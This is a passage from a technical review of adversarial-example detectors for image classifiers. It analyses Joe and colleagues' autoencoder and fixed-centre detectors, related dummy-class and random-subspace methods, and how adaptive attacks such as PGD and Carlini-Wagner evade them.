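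Joe and colleagues train one autoencoder for each class $c$. Its encoder produces two codes, $z_r$ for robust features and $z_v$ for vulnerable ones, each with eight numbers on MNIST. Let $P_r^c(x)$ and $P_v^c(x)$ be the probabilities that the model for class $c$ gives to the two codes of $x$. The attacker and the defender play a minimax game, in which each tries to undo the other's last move:

$$\min_{\theta^c}\max_{\delta}\;\log P_r^c(x+\delta)+\log\big(1-P_v^c(x+\delta)\big).$$

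The attacker starts from an image of another class and looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes it look like a benign member of class $c$ and unlike an attack. The defender then adjusts the model's weights $\theta^c$ to achieve the opposite. In practice, the defender minimises the loss

$$\begin{aligned}\ell^c=\;&\|x_b-D(z_r(x_b))\|^2+\|x_a-D(z_v(x_a))\|^2+\alpha\big[\mathrm{KL}(z_r(x_b))+\mathrm{KL}(z_v(x_a))\big]\\&-\beta\big[\log(1-\mathcal N(z_r(x_a)))+\log(1-\mathcal N(z_v(x_b)))\big],\end{aligned}$$

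where $x_b$ is a benign image of class $c$, $x_a$ is an adversarial image that the model takes for class $c$, $D$ is the decoder and $\mathcal N$ is the standard Gaussian density. The first two terms make the decoder rebuild benign images from robust codes and adversarial images from vulnerable codes. The KL terms measure how far those codes are from a standard Gaussian. The last bracket is a penalty for giving an adversarial image a typical robust code, or a benign image a typical vulnerable code. Joe and colleagues set $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=100$.

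Only the last bracket directly pushes the two kinds of image apart, and as printed it is very weak. In eight dimensions, the standard Gaussian density is at most $(2\pi)^{-4}\approx0.0006$, so even with $\beta=100$ each penalty can't exceed about 0.06. For the 64-number codes the team used for cat and dog photographs, the limit is about $3\times10^{-24}$, which ordinary computer arithmetic would round to zero. The team reports that training did separate the codes on MNIST, so their software may have scaled the density differently.

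The training loop for class $c$ works as follows:

1. Take benign images of every class except $c$.
2. Attack them with a loss that also penalises a high $P_v^c$. A binary search finds how much weight this penalty needs.
3. Add the images that get past the detector to a growing collection of attacks on class $c$.
4. Train the autoencoder to tell this collection apart from benign images of class $c$.
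5. Repeat until the attack fails.

Step 1 leaves out class $c$ because attacks that started from its own images would bring its robust features into the collection. Joe and colleagues argue that the defender must eventually win, because a model with finitely many weights has finitely many vulnerable features. This argument is weak because step 4 changes the weights, which can create new vulnerable features while removing old ones. Nothing guarantees that the loop ends.

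The training attacks are also unusually large. One version uses an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 on MNIST, which is enough to turn any digit into a uniform grey square. A classifier can't recover the digit from such an image, but a detector can still reject it.

To classify an image, the system computes $P_r^c(x)$ for every class and picks the class $\hat y$ with the highest value. It then flags the image if $P_v^{\hat y}(x)$ is much higher than it is for benign images of that class. This rule measures how closely an input resembles known attacks, whereas the detectors described so far mostly measure how closely it resembles benign data. A new kind of adversarial example could have an atypical vulnerable code, and the rule would then accept it. The system must also run every image through all the autoencoders, so the computation per image grows with the number of classes.

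### One encoder with fixed centres

In 2020, Joe, Hwang and Shin, with two new co-authors, replaced the autoencoders with a single encoder $H$, an ordinary image network without the usual classification layer. For $k$ classes, its output has $m=kl$ coordinates, or $l$ for each class. The centre $\mu_i$ of class $i$ has the value $M$ in that class's block of coordinates and 0 everywhere else. With three classes, $l=2$ and $M=10$, the centres are

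$$(10,10,0,0,0,0),\quad(0,0,10,10,0,0),\quad(0,0,0,0,10,10).$$

The adversarial centre is the origin, where every coordinate is 0.

Each class has a Gaussian density with identity covariance around its centre, so its likelihood depends only on the Euclidean distance to the centre. The designers fix the Gaussians in advance and train the network to fit them, whereas Lee and colleagues fitted Gaussians to a network that was already trained.

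Since the classes are equally common and have the same covariance, the most probable class is the one with the nearest centre. Expanding the squared distance gives a simpler description of this rule:

$$\|z-\mu_i\|^2=\|z\|^2-2M s_i+M^2l ,$$

where $s_i$ is the sum of the coordinates in block $i$. Only $s_i$ differs between classes, so the classifier picks the block with the largest sum. The detector then compares the distance to that class's centre with a threshold $\tau_i$, set so that it rejects 1% of the benign images in the class.

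### The training loop

Training alternates between attacking the network and updating it:

1. Take a batch of benign images. Attack each one with PGD, moving its representation towards the nearest wrong centre and checking at every step which wrong centre is nearest. On CIFAR-10, the $\ell_\infty$ budget is 0.03 and the attack takes 20 steps of 0.007.
2. Count the attack as successful if the representation ends up within the threshold of a wrong class, where the network would both misclassify the image and accept it.
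3. Give successful adversarial examples the extra label $k$, whose centre is the origin. Give failed ones the label of their true class.
4. Update the encoder to move every representation closer to the centre for its label.
5. Repeat with a new batch and the updated network, for 50 passes through the training data on MNIST and 70 on CIFAR-10.

The attack in step 1 already accounts for the detector, because the same distance determines both the label and whether the detector accepts the image.

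Successful attacks may be much rarer than other images in the batch. To keep the network from ignoring them, the loss averages the two groups separately and adds the averages:

$$L=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}d(x)+\frac{1}{|B\cup F|}\sum_{x\in B\cup F}d(x).$$

Here $S$ contains the successful attacks, $F$ the failed ones and $B$ the benign images, and $d(x)$ is the distance from the representation of $x$ to its assigned centre. If there is one successful attack and 100 other images, the attack has 100 times the weight of any other image.

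The paper states the goal as maximising a sum of likelihoods and treats this as equivalent to minimising distances, but the two would train the network very differently. The likelihood at a distance $d$ from the centre is proportional to $e^{-d^2/2}$, whose gradient has size $d\,e^{-d^2/2}$. This is 0.6 at a distance of 1 but about $2\times10^{-21}$ at a distance of 10, so the representations furthest from their centres would hardly move. The training probably minimised a distance or a negative log-likelihood, which don't have this problem.

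Step 3 combines two defences. Returning failed attacks to their true class is adversarial training, while sending successful ones to the origin builds the adversarial cluster. The team treated them differently because failed attacks don't form a cluster, and adding them to the adversarial cluster would make that cluster harder to learn.

As written, though, the rule works against the cluster it creates. Suppose the network has learned to send an attacked image of a dog to the origin. If the next attack on that image also ends there, it is outside the threshold of every wrong class, so the attack counts as failed. The training loop then labels the attacked image "dog" and pulls it away from the origin. As the network gets better at detecting attacks, fewer examples remain to train the adversarial cluster. This needn't hurt the defence, since classifying an attacked dog as a dog is at least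 as good as rejecting it, but much of the finished network's resistance may come from adversarial training rather than from the cluster.

### The geometry of the centres

Any two class centres differ by $M$ in $2l$ coordinates, so they are $M\sqrt{2l}$ apart. The adversarial centre is at the origin, so it is $M\sqrt l$ from every class centre.

For example, with ten classes, $M=10$ and $l=1$, the class centres are 14.1 apart and 10 from the origin. If the benign representations of a class followed a ten-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, a typical one would be about 3.1 from its centre and 99% would be within 4.82, which gives the detector's threshold. If an attack then moves an image's representation in a straight line from the centre of "dog" to the centre of "frog", the detector accepts it as a dog for the first 4.82 units, rejects it for the next 4.5 and accepts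 it as a frog after that.

The path never gets close to the origin. At its midpoint, the image is 7.1 from the origin and from both class centres. The detector rejects it there because it is too far from "dog" and "frog", whether or not there is an adversarial cluster.

The detector never uses the adversarial centre after training. It measures only the distance to the nearest benign centre and rejects any image beyond the threshold. In this illustration, checking the adversarial centre as well would change nothing, because any image within 4.82 of a class centre is more than 5 from the origin. Ignoring the adversarial cluster avoids the main weakness of the 2019 rule, because the detector also rejects attacks that land outside every known cluster.

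These figures aren't safety margins. Doubling $M$ and every output of the encoder would double all the distances, including the thresholds, and the detector would make the same decisions. The choice of $M$ can affect training, but a large value doesn't by itself make attacks harder. The threshold of 4.82 is also only a reference point, because training rewards the encoder for moving each image all the way to its centre, not for spreading the class out like a Gaussian. A real threshold has to come from measured distances.

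### Is a single adversarial cluster necessary?

The online abstract for the 2020 detector describes non-robust features as a common property of adversarial examples and argues that there should therefore be a matching cluster. The paper itself argues mainly from the overlap between adversarial and benign clusters in its t-SNE plots. It contrasts its definition of adversarial examples as clusters of representations with Ilyas and colleagues' definition of non-robust features as functions. The training loop never identifies non-robust features, so the detector could work even if the theory about them were wrong, and its success wouldn't confirm that theory.

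The detector only needs attacks to land outside the benign thresholds, so they don't have to form a cluster. The team says the adversarial cluster is necessary, though, because nobody can tell how well two clusters are separated by looking at only one. Training the network to form this cluster might help if what it learns about attacks in general carries over to new ones. It might also waste capacity, because the network has to map to the same point both a dog image altered to be classified as a frog and a ship image altered to be classified as a truck.

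DUCAT, the method in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), adds a "dummy" class for each real class to hold its adversarial examples, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs. The network should classify an adversarial image of a frog as "dummy frog". When it does, the system treats this as a sign of an attack but still answers "frog". With a single adversarial cluster at the origin, the system couldn't recover the true class, because an image's position there doesn't indicate it.

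Wang and colleagues proposed DUCAT, which adds a dummy class for each real one, after finding that four methods of adversarial training tended to fail on the same images. Up to 40% of attacked CIFAR-10 images fooled all four. This suggested to them that requiring a network to put an image and its attacked version in the same class is sometimes too strict. But when they trained a network to completely separate benign from adversarial images, it overfitted to the attack used in training. DUCAT therefore splits each label between the real class and its dummy, with more weight on the real class for benign images and on the dummy for adversarial ones.

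This warning also applies to the 2020 detector, because it assigns every successful attack entirely to the adversarial centre. Attacking the updated network in each round should stop it from memorising particular images, but every attack is PGD with the same norm and budget, so the network could overfit to that type of attack.

Extra classes can also make a defence look stronger than it is. A standard attack tries to make some other output higher than the true class $y$. Against DUCAT, the easiest way to do this is often to raise the dummy output $y+k$, which the system converts back to $y$. To cause a real error, the attack has to satisfy

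$$\max(z_y,\;z_{y+k})<\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+k\}}z_i ,$$

where $z_i$ is the network's output for class $i$. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, designed an attack that lowers both the true class and its dummy, giving more weight to whichever is harder to beat. On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, it reduced the measured accuracy of a leading dummy-class defence under attack from 58.61% to 29.52%. The 2020 training loop avoids this particular mistake by attacking towards wrong benign centres. An attack that only moved away from the true centre might stop at the origin, where the detector would reject it.

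### Comparing robust and non-robust predictions

A detector could also use mismatched features without needing an adversarial cluster, by predicting the class once from robust features and once from non-robust features and flagging the image if the predictions differ. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision*, built one with two encoders and a shared classifier. The classifier can take both encoders' outputs, or just one with zeros in place of the other, so it gives a combined prediction $h_s$, a robust prediction $h_r$ and a non-robust prediction $h_n$.

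All three predictions have to be right on benign images. What separates the two encoders is how training labels adversarial examples. If an attack turns a cat into a "dog", the robust prediction should still be "cat" and the non-robust prediction should be "dog". With $\ell$ for the classification loss and $\hat y$ for the wrong label, the total is

$$\ell(h_s(x),y)+\ell(h_r(x),y)+\ell(h_n(x),y)+\ell(h_r(x_{adv}),y)+\ell(h_n(x_{adv}),\hat y).$$

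The last term treats the wrong label as correct information about the non-robust features, much as Ilyas and colleagues did in their relabelling experiment. A stronger version of the method adds separate attacks on the robust and non-robust predictions.

On an equal mixture of benign and adversarial CIFAR-10 images, the basic version had a detection rate of 64.8% and the stronger one 68.8%, where guessing would score 50%. If these rates are overall accuracies, the stronger version caught between 43% and 55% of the attacks. This range follows from its accuracy on benign images, which was 88.7% for the robust prediction and 93.7% for the non-robust one. The two must therefore have disagreed on between 5% and 18% of benign images, which the detector would have flagged. The estimate is rough, because another figure in the same comparison doesn't fit this interpretation of the rate. Even so, flagging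 at least 5% of benign images to catch about half the attacks is a poor result.

The attacks in this test targeted the combined prediction, and Wang and colleagues didn't design them to make the two separate predictions agree. An attacker who wanted both predictions to agree on a wrong class could easily change the non-robust one, since training makes it sensitive to perturbations. Moving the robust prediction to the same class would be harder. A direct $\ell_\infty$ attack with a budget of 8/255 left the robust prediction right on 39.9% of images, the same as for an ordinary adversarially trained network. This detector is therefore unlikely to be much harder to fool than the robust prediction alone.

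### Comparing random subspaces

In *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina use disagreement to detect adversarial examples in an ordinary network without retraining it. They take the representation $z$ just before the classification layer and the average representation of each class, called its prototype. Their detector multiplies $z$ and the prototypes by a random matrix that reduces them from 512 dimensions to 16, then finds the prototype nearest to $z$. It does this with eight different matrices and flags the image if too few of the eight results agree.

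They argue that some random projections will reduce the influence of the manipulated non-robust features, revealing the true class. But a random matrix is not chosen to separate robust features from non-robust ones, and each of the 16 new coordinates mixes all 512 old ones. A simpler explanation is that the detector measures how close an image is to a tie between classes. After rescaling, random projection to $q$ dimensions preserves squared distances on average, but with a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/q}$, or 35% for $q=16$. An error of this size will rarely change which prototype is nearest if a benign image is five times as far from the second-nearest prototype as from the nearest, but it often will if an attacked image is nearly the same distance from two prototypes.

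The results fit this explanation fairly well. With an 18-layer network trained on SVHN, the AUC against PGD fell from 0.958 with 8 dimensions to 0.779 with 128. The distances are more accurate with 128 dimensions, and the answers change less often. On CIFAR-10, with 16 dimensions, the AUC was 0.964 for untargeted PGD but 0.858 for targeted PGD, which may move images further from a tie. Against targeted FGSM, the detector was barely better than guessing.

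The random-subspace detector has the practical advantage of needing very little data, all of it benign. Drenkow and colleagues calibrated it on about 400 benign images and compared it with versions of the Mahalanobis and LID detectors that also learned only from benign images. Against untargeted PGD on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis version had an AUC of 0.550, compared with about 0.96 for the random-subspace detector. With ten times as much data, the Mahalanobis version rose to 0.864 while the random-subspace detector stayed at about 0.96, so much of the original gap came from the small calibration set. On mini-ImageNet, which has larger and more varied photographs, the random-subspace detector's AUC against PGD was 0.760.

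Drenkow and colleagues leave attacks by someone who knows about the detector to future work, but they expect the vote between subspaces to give some protection because it has no gradient to follow. An attacker could get around this by minimising the image's distance to a wrong prototype in the full 512-dimensional space, since that distance has a gradient. Once the image is close enough to that prototype, nearly every random projection will assign it to the wrong class.

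## How well does learned separation work in tests?

The two detectors that Joe and colleagues trained to keep adversarial representations separate did very well against attackers who didn't know about them. The 2020 detector also beat most of its rivals against attackers who knew about it, but its lead depends on the type of perturbation, and one attack in the paper succeeds more often than the stated worst case.

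### The 2019 detector

Joe and colleagues first tested their autoencoder design on transferred attacks. They made adversarial examples against an ordinary classifier with FGSM, PGD, the momentum iterative method (MIM) and the Carlini-Wagner attack, then passed them to the detector. For both MNIST and the five clothing classes, they trained one version of the detector on MIM and another on Carlini-Wagner. The AUC was between 0.96 and 0.99 in all 16 combinations of dataset, training attack and test attack.

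The autoencoders were compared with an earlier detector, an auxiliary classifier that learns to tell adversarial inputs from benign ones. When both detectors were trained on MIM, the earlier one had an AUC of only 0.64 against Carlini-Wagner on both datasets, while the autoencoders scored 0.96 and 0.97. When both were trained on Carlini-Wagner, the earlier detector scored between 0.95 and 0.99 in every test, and the gap almost disappeared. So the autoencoders' main advantage was that they depended less on the choice of training attack.

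In the white-box test, a Carlini-Wagner attack adapted to the detector succeeded on an average of 30% of MNIST images and 19% of Fashion-MNIST images. Its changes to the images had an average $\ell_2$ length of about 5.1 on MNIST and 4.4 on Fashion-MNIST, both more than twice the budget of 2.0 that the team later used for MNIST.

These success rates are probably too low, for two reasons. First, Joe and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the image looked less like an attack than the average benign image of the predicted class and also had a more typical robust code than average. Many benign images would fail that test, so a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would have to be much more lenient and would miss more attacks. Second, the attack looks for a small change but sets no upper limit on its size, so an attacker could replace any picture with a real picture of another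 class that meets both conditions. A perfect attack would therefore succeed every time, and the gap between 30% and 100% is due to the weakness of this attack.

The team responds to the second point by arguing that a change that large no longer counts as an adversarial attack, because it alters what the picture shows. In their examples, sneakers turn into sandals and cats gain the long snouts of dogs, while the same attack on other detectors leaves the object recognisable. This is a good sign, but the evidence consists of selected pictures. Measuring how often people give the attacked images a new label would provide more convincing evidence.

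### How the 2020 evaluation worked

The 2020 evaluation was much more thorough. Joe and colleagues used seven attacks. Four were white-box attacks adapted to each defence: PGD, MIM, Carlini-Wagner and FGSM. The other three were black-box:

- The transfer attack uses examples made on a substitute network.
- Natural evolution strategies (NES) estimates the gradient from the network's output probabilities at random nearby points.
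- The boundary attack needs only the predicted label. It starts from an input that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original image.

PGD was the main test. The team ran targeted and untargeted versions in all four norms, with two budgets for $\ell_\infty$, making ten tests per dataset. Each attack took 1,000 steps, by which point the success ratio had levelled off in trial runs. They tried three to eight step sizes and reported the worst result for the defender.

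They compared their detector with LID, the Mahalanobis detector (on CIFAR-10 only), feature squeezing, which checks whether a prediction changes after filtering the image, and a variational autoencoder that uses Gaussian clusters and also checks how well it can rebuild the image. They turned three classifiers into detectors by rejecting any image whose predicted class had a low probability. These were an undefended network, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and a network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between outputs on clean and perturbed images.

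The most informative comparison is with L-Ben, an ablation (a copy of the method with one part removed). L-Ben has the same fixed class centres and distance test, but its training gives adversarial examples their true labels and never sends any to the origin.

### Results against adaptive PGD

The table shows attack success ratios at a 1% false-positive rate, for untargeted attacks. Lower is better for the defender.

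| Dataset and budget | 2020 detector | No adversarial cluster (L-Ben) | Mądry | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_1$ 50 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_0$ 20 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
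| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| MNIST, $\ell_2$ 2.0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| MNIST, $\ell_1$ 15 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| MNIST, $\ell_0$ 25 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The detectors that model an ordinary network did far worse. In the first CIFAR-10 test, the attack got past LID and the Mahalanobis detector every time.

The 2020 detector was trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks with budgets of 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. At those budgets, it does no better than TRADES, which has no adversarial cluster and wasn't designed as a detector. It does better than TRADES against some attacks that differ from those in training. Doubling the CIFAR-10 budget raises the attack's success ratio to 0.61 for the 2020 detector and 0.82 for TRADES, and the detector also has a clear advantage against $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks. On MNIST, however, the ablation,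 Mądry's network and TRADES all do better than the full detector against untargeted $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ attacks.

The success ratio covers only images the classifier got right before the attack, so it doesn't reflect differences in ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the 2020 detector's network classified 84% of benign images correctly, compared with 87% for both the ablation and Mądry's network and 83% for TRADES. Multiplying each accuracy by the share of attacks that failed roughly estimates the share of all test images that survive the first attack in the table. This is about 50% for the 2020 detector and TRADES, 49% for Mądry's network and 39% for the ablation.

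### The headline figures

The abstract of the 2020 paper reports that the detector lowers worst-case attack success ratios by up to 45% on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10. These look like relative reductions from the worst case for Mądry's network, from 0.94 to 0.51 on MNIST and from 0.98 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10. In percentage points, the reductions are 43 and 26, or 34 and 22 when compared with the ablation. Both worst cases come from attacks outside the training budget, where the detector has its largest lead.

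In the worst case, an attacker who uses the right norm gets past the detector on 72% of the CIFAR-10 images that it would otherwise handle correctly.

The 2020 detector does less well when measured by AUC. On CIFAR-10, Mądry's network and TRADES both have higher AUCs than the detector in nine of the ten PGD tests. The detector's lowest AUC is 0.32, well below chance, against untargeted $\ell_1$ attacks. Adversarial examples in that test usually end up closer to a class centre than benign images do. The attack keeps reducing the distance to a wrong centre for all 1,000 steps, so when it succeeds, it tends to produce a representation that looks more normal than a benign image's.

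Allowing more false positives therefore helps little in the worst cases. For untargeted $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.06, the success ratio is 0.61 at a 1% false-positive rate, 0.58 at 5% and 0.56 at 10%. Going from 1% to 10% rejects about 9% of the previously accepted benign images and stops about 8% of the previously successful attacks, which is about what rejecting images at random would do. The same change helps more against $\ell_2$ attacks with a budget of 1.0, where it cuts the ratio from 0.48 to 0.34, and helps most on MNIST, as in the earlier example with a budget of 0.4.

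### Attacks that beat PGD

The stated worst case for MNIST, 0.51, comes only from the PGD tests. In a separate set of tests, Joe and colleagues ran other adaptive attacks at looser thresholds. The following figures are for untargeted attacks on MNIST with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.0:

| Attack and false-positive rate | 2020 detector | L-Ben | Undefended | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2% | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
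| Carlini-Wagner, 2% | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 5% | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.03 |

Carlini-Wagner succeeds eleven times as often as PGD against the 2020 detector, with the same budget and threshold. The detector would reject fewer images at a 1% false-positive rate than at 2%, so the success ratio at 1% must be at least 0.57, and 0.51 can't be the worst case. Against this attack, the 2020 detector does no better than an undefended network that rejects low-confidence images, and far worse than the ablation or TRADES. Joe and colleagues acknowledge that Carlini-Wagner is the stronger attack on their MNIST detector, but cite the AUC of 0.93 as a sign that the detector still works. However, a high AUC can hide failures at strict thresholds, as it did in the earlier MNIST example.

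This result also casts doubt on the other PGD figures. The levelling-off after 1,000 steps shows that more PGD steps wouldn't help, but a different search method can still find adversarial examples that PGD misses. MIM also did better than PGD against the 2020 detector. On MNIST, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.4 and 2% false positives, MIM succeeded on 49% of images and PGD on 32%. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.06 and 5% false positives, MIM succeeded on 68% and PGD on 58%.

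In both of those MIM tests, the detector still did better than the ablation and TRADES. On CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0 and 5% false positives, Carlini-Wagner had a success ratio of 0.37 against the detector, compared with 0.66 against the ablation and 0.54 against TRADES. Even if 0.57 replaces 0.51 as the detector's worst case on MNIST, it is still lower than the worst case of every other defence in the comparison. But the tests of attacks other than PGD covered only a few settings, and none used $\ell_1$, the norm in which PGD did best on CIFAR-10.

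### How much does the adversarial cluster contribute?

Most of the protection on CIFAR-10 comes from adversarial training. Averaged over the ten PGD tests, the attack success ratio is 0.98 for the undefended network, 0.59 for the ablation (adversarial training with fixed centres) and 0.43 for the full detector, which adds the cluster. By this measure, adversarial training with fixed centres accounts for about 70% of the improvement and the cluster for the other 30%. The proportions vary a lot between tests: adversarial training accounts for three quarters of the improvement at the training budget, but the cluster accounts for most of it against untargeted $\ell_1$ attacks.

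On MNIST the average is 0.17 for the full detector and 0.20 for the ablation, so the cluster adds little overall. It helps against $\ell_\infty$ attacks but hurts against $\ell_0$ attacks. The ablation would have a slightly better average if the Carlini-Wagner result at 2% replaced the full detector's PGD result in the untargeted $\ell_2$ test.

Even the 30% on CIFAR-10 may not be due to the cluster. The full method gives extra weight to successful attacks when they are rare, but the ablation's description doesn't mention this. If the ablation lacked the weighting, the two versions differed in how much they emphasized successful attacks during training as well as in where they sent them. The ablation also seems to be a weak form of adversarial training, since at the training budget it let through 55% of attacks, compared with 44% for Mądry's network. Some of the cluster's apparent benefit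 may come from making up for that weakness. The tables don't report variation between training runs, so it's hard to know how far to trust the smaller differences.

An ablation with the same weighting would help to settle this, as would counting how many attacked test images end up near the origin. If few do, the cluster may be changing how the network trains without catching many attacks afterwards.

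Rejecting images at a strict threshold seems to add little resistance to attack when the network is already robust. *GAT* (2019), which describes a different adversarially trained detector, reports results for Mądry's network with no detector attached. The network classifies 87.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and makes errors on 53.1% of attacked images at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, so the attack fooled it on about 46% of the images it had got right. When Joe and colleagues let a network of this kind reject its least confident predictions, at nearly the same budget, the attack succeeded on 44%. The comparison is rough because the attacks weren't identical.

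### Checks for obfuscated gradients

A defence has obfuscated gradients if it makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Gradient-based attacks then fail, so the defence looks stronger than it is. Joe and colleagues checked for this problem in several ways.

The first test used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1.0, which lets an attacker turn any image into any other, so a working attack should always succeed. Against the 2020 detector at a 5% false-positive rate, PGD succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images.

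The same check reveals a problem with the comparison. Against the undefended MNIST network, PGD with this unlimited budget succeeded on only 1% of images at a 5% false-positive rate, no more than with a budget of 0.4. The network can't really be that resistant. The attack's loss compares the scores of the true class and one wrong class, but the network's confidence depends on all ten classes, which may be why the attack so often failed to produce a confident wrong answer. The same kind of attack also made TRADES look too robust, with a success ratio of 0.81 where the true value is 1. The MNIST attack-success figures for these defences are therefore probably too low, and the 2020 detector's lead over them at a budget of 0.4 could be larger than reported.

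The second check compared white-box and black-box attacks. An attacker who sees less should do worse, and if black-box attacks do better, the white-box gradients are probably misleading. The 2020 detector passed:

| CIFAR-10 attack, 1% false positives | $\ell_\infty$ 0.06 | $\ell_2$ 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive PGD | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| NES | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Boundary | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Transferred examples with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03 succeeded on only 2% of images. The NES result is the most useful, because NES can follow a slope even when the network's own gradient is useless. We can learn very little from the boundary attack, because it also failed almost completely against the undefended network. It probably failed because it ends close to a decision boundary, where any test of confidence or distance will reject the image.

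The third check varied the step size, which made little difference to the results. Together, these checks make it unlikely that the 2020 detector's gradients are useless, but they didn't reveal how weak $\ell_2$ PGD was on MNIST. Carlini-Wagner, which also uses gradients, was a much better attack there, so the gradients contained useful information that PGD didn't use.

### Later work

As of December 2026, nobody outside the team that built the two detectors seems to have published a replication of either one, or an attack designed specifically for the 2020 version. All the figures above for both detectors therefore come from that team. To the team's credit, they include the strongest evidence against the 2020 detector, but an outside attacker with more time might well find a stronger attack.

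Levi and Kontorovich (2023), in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, give every class a twin for its adversarial examples, as DUCAT later did, and convert a prediction of the twin back to the original class. Their network classified 95.01% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so giving adversarial examples separate classes need not lower clean accuracy much. However, they prioritize accuracy over maximum robustness and use the extra classes to improve classification, not to reject images.

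*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) trains a network with one or more "abstain" classes. The network's answer on an attacked image counts as correct if it is either the true class or an abstain class, and one term of the training loss uses the smaller of the losses for these two outcomes. Training therefore doesn't pull detected attacks back towards their true class, which the 2020 rule can do.

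The closest recent comparison is the detector in *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026). It leaves the original classifier unchanged and adds a second network, the verifier, trained on attacks designed to fool both. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives a low probability to the classifier's answer. The training attacks are also designed to imitate the internal activations of real members of the target class, so that the verifier learns from examples that are hard to detect.

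In their ablation, adversarial training of the verifier produced most of the gain in robustness, while imitating activations mainly improved accuracy on clean images. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 ablation of the 2020 detector, although the two designs use representations differently.

At a false-positive rate of about 5% on CIFAR-10, 57% of adversarial examples got past the verifier under adaptive PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Two other $\ell_\infty$ attacks, which the verifier had not trained on, had almost the same success rate. Under a Carlini-Wagner-style attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3.0, the rate rose to 96%. Some of this increase may come from the larger perturbation rather than the change of norm, because changing every colour value by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of only 1.7. On STL-10, a dataset of larger photographs, the $\ell_2$ attack succeeded less often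 than the $\ell_\infty$ ones, with 38% of examples getting past the verifier compared with 51%.

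## Why do attackers who know the detector usually succeed?

A likelihood-based detector and the classifier it protects both use the network's representation, which is a differentiable function of the image. An attacker who has the network can compute how each pixel affects the detector's score, just as PGD computes how each pixel affects the classification loss. The attacker can then add a term for evading the detector to the attack's objective.

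Let $s(x)$ be the detector's score, such as a Mahalanobis distance or a negative log-likelihood, and suppose that the detector rejects inputs that score above $\tau$. An attacker who wants the label $t$ can minimise

$$L(f(x+\delta),t)+\lambda\,\max\big(s(x+\delta)-\tau,\,0\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon .$$

The first term falls as the classifier moves towards the answer $t$. The second is positive only while the detector would reject the image, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. For the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class $t$, the gradient is

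$$\nabla_x\,d_t^2=2\,J(x)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(\phi(x)-\hat\mu_t\big),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the representation and $J(x)$ is the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the pixels. A white-box attacker has everything on the right-hand side. The detector of Lee and colleagues even computes this gradient itself, when it moves each image slightly towards the nearest class mean before scoring it. An attacker can repeat the same step with the mean of a wrong class.

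If the classifier picks the nearest centre and the detector measures the distance to it, the attacker's objective needs only one term, because moving close to a wrong centre both changes the label and lowers the detector's score. Evading the detector can still require a larger change, as in the two-feature illustration, where the smallest successful change rose from 0.40 to 1.04. In ordinary deep networks the increase is often small, because tiny changes to the pixels can move the representation almost anywhere.

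### Copying another image's representation

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, demonstrated this with an attack that uses neither a label nor a detector. They took a source image $I_s$ and an unrelated guide image $I_g$, and looked for a small change to the source that would give it the guide's representation:

$$\min_I\;\|\phi(I)-\phi(I_g)\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|I-I_s\|_\infty\le\delta .$$

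They usually set $\delta$ to 10 on a colour scale of 0 to 255, a change that is hard to see. In the last hidden layer of Caffenet, an early ImageNet classifier, the altered image was about 12% as far from the guide as the source was. In a test of 100 random pairs, the network never gave the altered image the source's label, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's.

The altered images' representations also resembled those of natural images. In 71% of the pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images of the guide's class. When Sabour and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to natural images around the guide, the altered image had a likelihood similar to that of nearby natural images. Adversarial images from an attack on the label alone fitted such a model poorly. This helps explain why detectors do well against attackers who ignore them. An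 attack that only has to change the label can produce an unusual representation, but an attacker can avoid this by targeting the representation too.

If two images have the same representation, every score computed from that representation is the same for both. If they are merely close, and the score changes by at most $K$ for each unit of distance, then

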